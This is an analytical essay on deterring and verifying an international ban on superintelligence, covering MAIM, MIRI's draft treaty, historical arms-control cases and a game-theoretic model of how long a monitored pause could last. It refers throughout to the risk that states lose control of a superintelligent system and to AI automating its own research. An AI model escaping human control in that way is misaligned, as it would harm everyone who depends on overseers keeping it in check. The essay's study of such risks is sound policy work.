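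David Abecassis criticized MAIM in April 2025 and co-wrote the draft treaty with three others seven months later. The two positions are consistent because he objected to how MAIM would deter states, not to deterrence itself. In MIRI's essay, he begins with Yudkowsky's proposal, which he says assumes that others can detect and interrupt AI progress early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. He thinks a recursion is a poor threshold because a rival could approach it in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after initial training.

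Limits on chips and computation avoid much of this difficulty, since inspectors can count chips without knowing how capable a model will be. A treaty also avoids the circularity that Abecassis found in MAIM, because states would admit inspectors by agreement.

His doubts about whether sabotage can do more than delay a project also apply to the treaty. The treaty would help most against a state that openly broke the rules at its declared data centers, because everyone would know where those centers were, and less against a state with a secret cluster.

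### Whether the danger itself is enough

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that an ASI treaty would need much enforcement. They argue that if a state raced to build ASI, its rivals might attack, it might lose control of the system, and whoever controlled the system might become powerful enough to end democracy at home. If both sides understand these dangers, each prefers mutual restraint and will race only if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma.

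In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These payoffs have the same order as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, but mutual restraint is worth far more than racing alone. A state should therefore hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is above one ninth, rather than one third, so even quite unreliable inspections could be enough.

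Another example in the paper makes cooperation look harder. Suppose the United States thinks that building ASI carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it, but that China has a 20 percent chance of building ASI if the United States does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. To change that, inspections would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, which means more than 90 percent confidence in Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman then add the risks of war and domestic upheaval, which they think make restraint clearly better. The gap between one ninth and 90 percent shows how much depends on what leaders believe about those risks.

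Katzke and Futerman cite the airstrikes Yudkowsky proposed as an example of the strong enforcement they consider unnecessary. Yet they agree that a country developing ASI would probably come into conflict with its adversaries. Once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, they write, the prospect of such conflict "may be enforcement enough".

If a government holds back from building ASI because its rivals might attack, deterrence is working whether or not a treaty mentions it. Without any fear of attack, only the risk of losing control and the danger of concentrated power would remain as reasons to hold back. The risk of losing control would restrain leaders who believed in it, but the danger of concentrated power might not, since the leaders deciding whether to build ASI could expect to hold that power themselves.

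The subtitle of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) expresses a similar premise, that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues would presumably agree, but they want the option of using force against governments that wrongly expect to benefit from a recklessly built ASI.

If racing alone is worth more than mutual restraint, as advocates of racing assume (say, 4 rather than 3), a state that trusts its rival to hold back will still race unless it expects a penalty greater than 1. In Katzke and Futerman's example, racing alone is worth 8 less than restraint, so a penalty would hardly matter. Force is therefore most useful against a government that thinks it could win the race, and a treaty among governments that all feared ASI could probably work with much less of it.

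If a threat of attack will exist anyway, there is a good case for writing it down, since a written rule can set limits and reduce the misunderstandings that worry Yudkowsky. But a clause permitting attacks could make states less willing to sign a treaty. It also would not make the threat much more credible, because Article XII allows parties to act without obliging them to. Mazarr's proposed pledge not to preempt would rule out such attacks.

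### What past cases show

Scher and colleagues support Article XII with several historical cases. They caution that precedents show a measure is politically and practically possible, not that it will work, and the historical record supports this caution.

**Iran.** Stuxnet, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010, but Iran continued to enrich uranium. The 2015 nuclear deal did more to restrain Iran, which accepted limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. In August, Scher said he did not think anyone yet knew how effective the strikes had been. Iran had suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July, which made it harder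 to find out.

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors oversaw the elimination of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. When Iraq obstructed them, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely because it believed that Iraq still had such weapons, and found no stockpiles. Inspections backed by force helped disarm Iraq, but only after it had lost a war. The invasion shows that evidence a government considers credible can be wrong, and that a campaign against weapons can end in the regime change that Article XII forbids.

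North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The drafters cite the UN sanctions that followed as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. They also acknowledge that the consequences did not stop North Korea, which has since tested more weapons. No country bombed its nuclear facilities, so the case is a precedent for sanctions but not for the military measures in Article XII.

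Yudkowsky also cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. Without it, he argues, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an online discussion of his article, one commenter pointed out that neither this attack nor Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected Syrian nuclear facility led to war. The commenter added that historians debate the effects of the Osirak strike. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons.

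That reply also applies to the draft's cases, none of which shows force stopping a weapons program in a nuclear-armed great power. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a closer parallel to a dispute between the United States and China. After concluding that Russia was violating it, the United States withdrew in 2019 rather than attack the missiles. In an ASI treaty, the threat to resume development might deter some cheating without force, but carrying it out would restart the race.

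The drafters' notes on Article XV suggest less violent ways to stop a superpower that leaves the treaty. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers that let either government permanently shut down the other's chips. New chips could need continuing approval from several countries to keep working. Countries could also place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

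The drafters left these ideas out and chose what they call minimal deterrence methods. Shutting down chips remotely would be less dangerous than bombing them, but each government would have to give its main rival power over its AI industry before any dispute arose. Current chips are also not secure enough, Scher said in his talk, to enforce rules against a state that owns them and can tamper with them.

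## Whether verification makes deterrence more stable

A government that relies on sabotage to keep a rival from building ASI might attack a harmless project, or overlook a dangerous one until it is too late to respond. Proponents of verification argue that inspections would make both mistakes rarer. Inspections would also let governments draw red lines earlier, because an inspector can count the chips in a building long before anyone could prove that an intelligence recursion had begun.

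### What espionage would miss

Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers gives an example of each mistake. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was pulling ahead, when the chips were for a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington would then sabotage a harmless project and might provoke retaliation. Or American spies might fail to notice a powerful new model architecture, and China could reach superintelligence before anyone tried to stop it. A country that makes the second mistake could lose its independence, so a government that can't tell which situation it is in may prefer to attack. Its rival can foresee this and may try to attack first.

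Arnold sees four obstacles to watching a rival's progress from outside:

- Chips, computing power and data centers may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, architectures and use of data can matter as much. DeepSeek-R1, which needed much less infrastructure than American models, surprised senior officials in Washington in January 2025.
- A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it in time.
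- Many companies work on frontier AI, some of them at several sites.
- Spying is itself provocative. An agent who can judge how far a rival has come can probably also steal its methods, and the rival may respond with more secrecy or with false information that makes its program look weaker.

Inspections would help most with false alarms about hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start this immediately if they allowed access. Inspectors who also saw how the chips were used could confirm that China's stockpile was running a cloud service. They would be less likely to discover a new architecture, which a small team might design without unusual hardware.

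### Abecassis's seven conditions

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Verification would mainly improve the first three, which concern the red line.

| Condition | What verification could change |
|---|---|
| A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Makes earlier red lines practical, so that less dangerous work escapes them |
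| Others can monitor the red line | Improves this directly |
| States can communicate the red line clearly | Helps, because inspectors need an agreed definition |
| The state making the threat is able to carry it out | Little, apart from helping to locate targets |
| It is willing to carry it out | Little, though better evidence makes an attack easier to justify |
| The threatened cost exceeds what the other state could gain | Nothing |
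| The other state responds to costs and benefits | Nothing |

Abecassis thinks MAIM's main problem is the lack of a clear, monitorable red line, so improving the first three conditions would be valuable. But he doubts that the last four hold. Leaders who expect either to dominate the world or to be dominated may not care much about a delay. Governments may let companies press ahead because they fear that any interference would make them lose the race. He also thinks that neither the United States nor China is content with the status quo.

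Accurate information also reassures a government only if the news is good. If inspectors confirmed that a rival was a few months from ASI, the government would lose one of its best reasons to hold off on sabotage, which is uncertainty about how close the rival is.

### Approaching recursion by degrees

OpenAI's progress in 2026 illustrates Abecassis's worry that a rival could approach a recursion in small steps. In September, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's agents were producing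 more than three days of research output for every day of human work. But people still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI.

OpenAI is therefore well past using AI only as an assistant, but its research is not fully autonomous. If the share of those tasks in which people intervene fell to a fifth, and later to a twentieth, a rival would never see an obvious moment to act. Inspectors with access to the company's records could measure how often people intervened, but negotiators would still have to choose a threshold, and a company could stay just within it by having someone approve each experiment. The public figures also come from OpenAI, and a secret government project would presumably publish nothing.

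Abecassis has two further objections to drawing the line at recursion. First, recursion is about the latest point at which a rival could respond, since there may be little distance between AI that writes software on its own, which everyone accepts, and a cyberweapon that disables a nuclear arsenal. Second, a narrower line around AI that is good at AI research wouldn't work well, because new models improve across the board. A company that trains the best programming model will probably also get better at automating AI research, whether or not it means to.

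He would therefore draw the line at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in data centers. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) compares two nuclear bans, which helps explain why this line would be easier to check. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, applies to a few large plants that work slowly and are hard to disguise. A ban on turning the material into weapons would be much harder to verify, because that work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing of conventional explosives. Making advanced chips is more like producing fissile material, and starting a recursion is more like turning it into a weapon.

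Hardware also gives inspectors something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, whereas no comparable test shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. Counting chips doesn't provide such a test, but it makes the need for one less urgent.

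However, a red line set earlier in AI development prohibits more harmless activity, as the low training limits in MIRI's draft treaty do. It may also make the threat of force less credible, because a government that might risk war over an intelligence recursion is less likely to risk it over a half-built chip factory. But that government would have years to try sanctions or export controls first.

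### How long a verified pause could last

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether an agreement such as Plan A could hold and models how much monitoring a pause in AI development would need. Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centers during the pause. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, report that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in data centers large enough to declare.

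In Gan's game, each country either pauses or advances in secret, with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | *C* = 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond in time | *T* = 3.2 |
| Both countries race | *R* = 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | *S* = 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so each country is tempted to cheat. If its rival finds out in time, the rival resumes development and the cheater gets only 1.0. Let *q* be the chance of this happening. Cheating does not pay if

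*qR* + (1 − *q*)*T* ≤ *C*

With Gan's numbers, *q* has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. Suppose that monitoring turns up evidence of cheating at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the response window is *w* months. The chance of a timely finding is then 1 − *e*⁻ᵐʷ, so the minimum monitoring rate is

*m* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* = 0.383/*w*

A 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings a month, which means that it would take 31 months on average to catch a cheater.

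However, Gan sets the cost of monitoring to each country at 27 times *m*, the number of findings a month. A country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, so it will accept at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the response window is at least 6.9 months.

The window starts at 12 months and gets shorter. Gan assumes that one country is six months behind the other and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. It has less to pick up as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. But the total stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner, even though neither side's AI has visibly improved.

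| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The pause can hold through month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could hold through month 31.8, and if monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree to a pause. If the leader needed two months to resume development after a finding, the pause could hold only through month 10.9. An agreement that also committed both countries to the same safety research could last until month 25.5, because mutual restraint would be less risky and therefore worth more.

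Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide some of them, so these dates are not forecasts. The result also depends on the size of the leader's advantage. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and a pause could not begin at Gan's baseline monitoring cost.

The reason the window shrinks is more robust than the dates, and it supports Abecassis's preference for controlling chips. If the two countries limited chip production as well as training, the window would shrink more slowly. In a comment on the announcement of Plan A, one of the people who worked on the plan favors a similar variant, with heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power instead of a large build-out of data centers.

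Monitoring that deters a government from cheating also doesn't necessarily make ASI unlikely if the government cheats anyway. At Gan's minimum level of monitoring, such an attempt would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Adding the threat of sabotage

In Gan's model, the penalty for a violation is that the rival resumes development. Gan doesn't consider sabotage, but the same formula works with a harsher penalty. If, for example, a maiming attack leaves a caught violator with a payoff of 0.6 instead of 1.0, the required chance of detection falls from about 32 percent to about 27 percent (0.7/2.6). If refusing the agreement still leads to an ordinary race, each country will pay as much for monitoring as before, and the shortest workable window falls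 from 6.9 to 5.6 months. The pause can then hold until a little after month 24, about five months longer than in Gan's example.

The threat of sabotage could strengthen the agreement more if it also made having no agreement worse. If both countries expected a payoff of only 0.6 without a deal, because they would sabotage each other's projects, each would gain 1.9 from a pause and give up more to keep it. The pause could then last until about month 30. This is the most favorable case for combining sabotage with inspections, and it rests on three assumptions that may not hold.

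First, the other side must want to carry out its threat of sabotage. After catching a violator, it could instead resume its own development and get a payoff of 1.0. It will choose sabotage only if it expects to do at least that well after accounting for the risk of retaliation. Otherwise the violator can ignore the threat, and the penalty is no worse than in Gan's original model.

Sabotage may be the more believable threat if leaders think racing is extremely dangerous, because a limited cyberattack might be a better response than joining a race that would probably kill everyone. Gan also tests the much higher risks in the underlying scenario, where a race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed this would rather keep waiting than resume development, even if a rival cheated, so no amount of monitoring could deter cheating for about the first six months.

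Second, Gan's model assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent country. If a compliant country instead had a 10 percent chance of being penalized by mistake, complying would be worth less, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating would rise from 27 to 34 percent with sabotage, or from 32 to 39 percent without it. Sabotage would still reduce the monitoring needed, but each false alarm would lower the innocent country's payoff by 1.9 rather than 1.5, so better inspections matter most when the penalty is harsh.

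The third assumption is that the victim of the attack does not strike back, since Gan's game ends after the response. A real victim might retaliate, which could leave both countries worse off than a race would.

### A register of data centers is also a list of targets

The main objection to the claim that verification makes deterrence more stable comes from Coe and Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is rare. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection satisfies both requirements. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

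Coe and Vaynman's most troubling example is Iraq. American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons, although it had suspended its programs by 1996. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security. A government that treats refusal of inspections as grounds for sabotage could make the same mistake, because it is hard to tell whether a country is hiding a breakout or its own weaknesses.

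An AI agreement would create a similar problem. A rival could use a register of data centers to choose targets, and inspectors might also learn how each site is powered and cooled and how well it is guarded. The addresses of the biggest sites alone would reveal little, since rivals can already find those sites by satellite. A register would reveal more about smaller clusters, which MIRI's draft treaty would also require states to declare.

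Some exposure helps deterrence, because MAIM depends on data centers staying vulnerable. But the register would list only the sites that a country had declared. It would help a rival respond if the country expelled the inspectors and began a prohibited training run at one of those sites, but it would be less useful against a secret cluster. Inspectors who had accounted for most of the country's chips could still tell how many were missing.

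The threat of sabotage also makes inspections more dangerous to accept. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a state refuses inspectors because it fears the other side will use what the inspectors learn in an attack. MAIM's supporters want each side to announce that it may attack, which gives a rival reason both to prove its innocence and to keep inspectors out. China may fear inspections more than the United States does. Arnold thinks American AI companies are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, so China would learn less from inspections and reveal more. The Soviet Union resisted inspections during the Cold War partly for this reason.

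The severity of the conflict between transparency and security depends on what inspectors need to see. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but verifying limits on AI models would probably mean disclosing algorithms, training data and plans for using the models, which could expose military and commercial secrets. This is a strong argument against inspecting models or research, but a weaker one against counting chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also lists this conflict among the main challenges, but holds that verification may be workable.

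Earlier arms agreements succeeded when inspectors needed to see very little. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not military aircraft, because factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers. Large data centers are as easy to spot as battleships, but also as easy to convert as aircraft factories. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two countries later agreed on narrower ones. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured the neutrons a missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical.

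Something similar might work for chips, especially if governments kept military AI in separate buildings. A neutral organization could inspect the sites and report only whether a country was complying, but governments might not trust it because the teams in Iraq were infiltrated. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes Plan A as putting computing power in countries outside the agreement, with military forces watching it. That would keep inspectors away from each side's other secrets, but it would deliberately leave valuable data centers easy to attack.

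Gan's model counts the resources that inspections use but not the security risk they create. Coe and Vaynman think the security risk matters more, because inspection budgets are usually tiny compared with the costs of an arms race. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for verifying Plan A would cost less than $10 billion. If the risk of exposing targets raised the total cost of monitoring by about three quarters, neither country would agree to Gan's pause. A much smaller increase would cancel the benefit of threatening sabotage. In the simpler calculation above, where a caught violator gets 0.6 and refusing a deal leads to an ordinary race, the threat reduces the monitoring needed by about 18 percent. If the threat also raised the cost of accepting each inspection by more than 22 percent, the pause would end sooner than it would without the threat.
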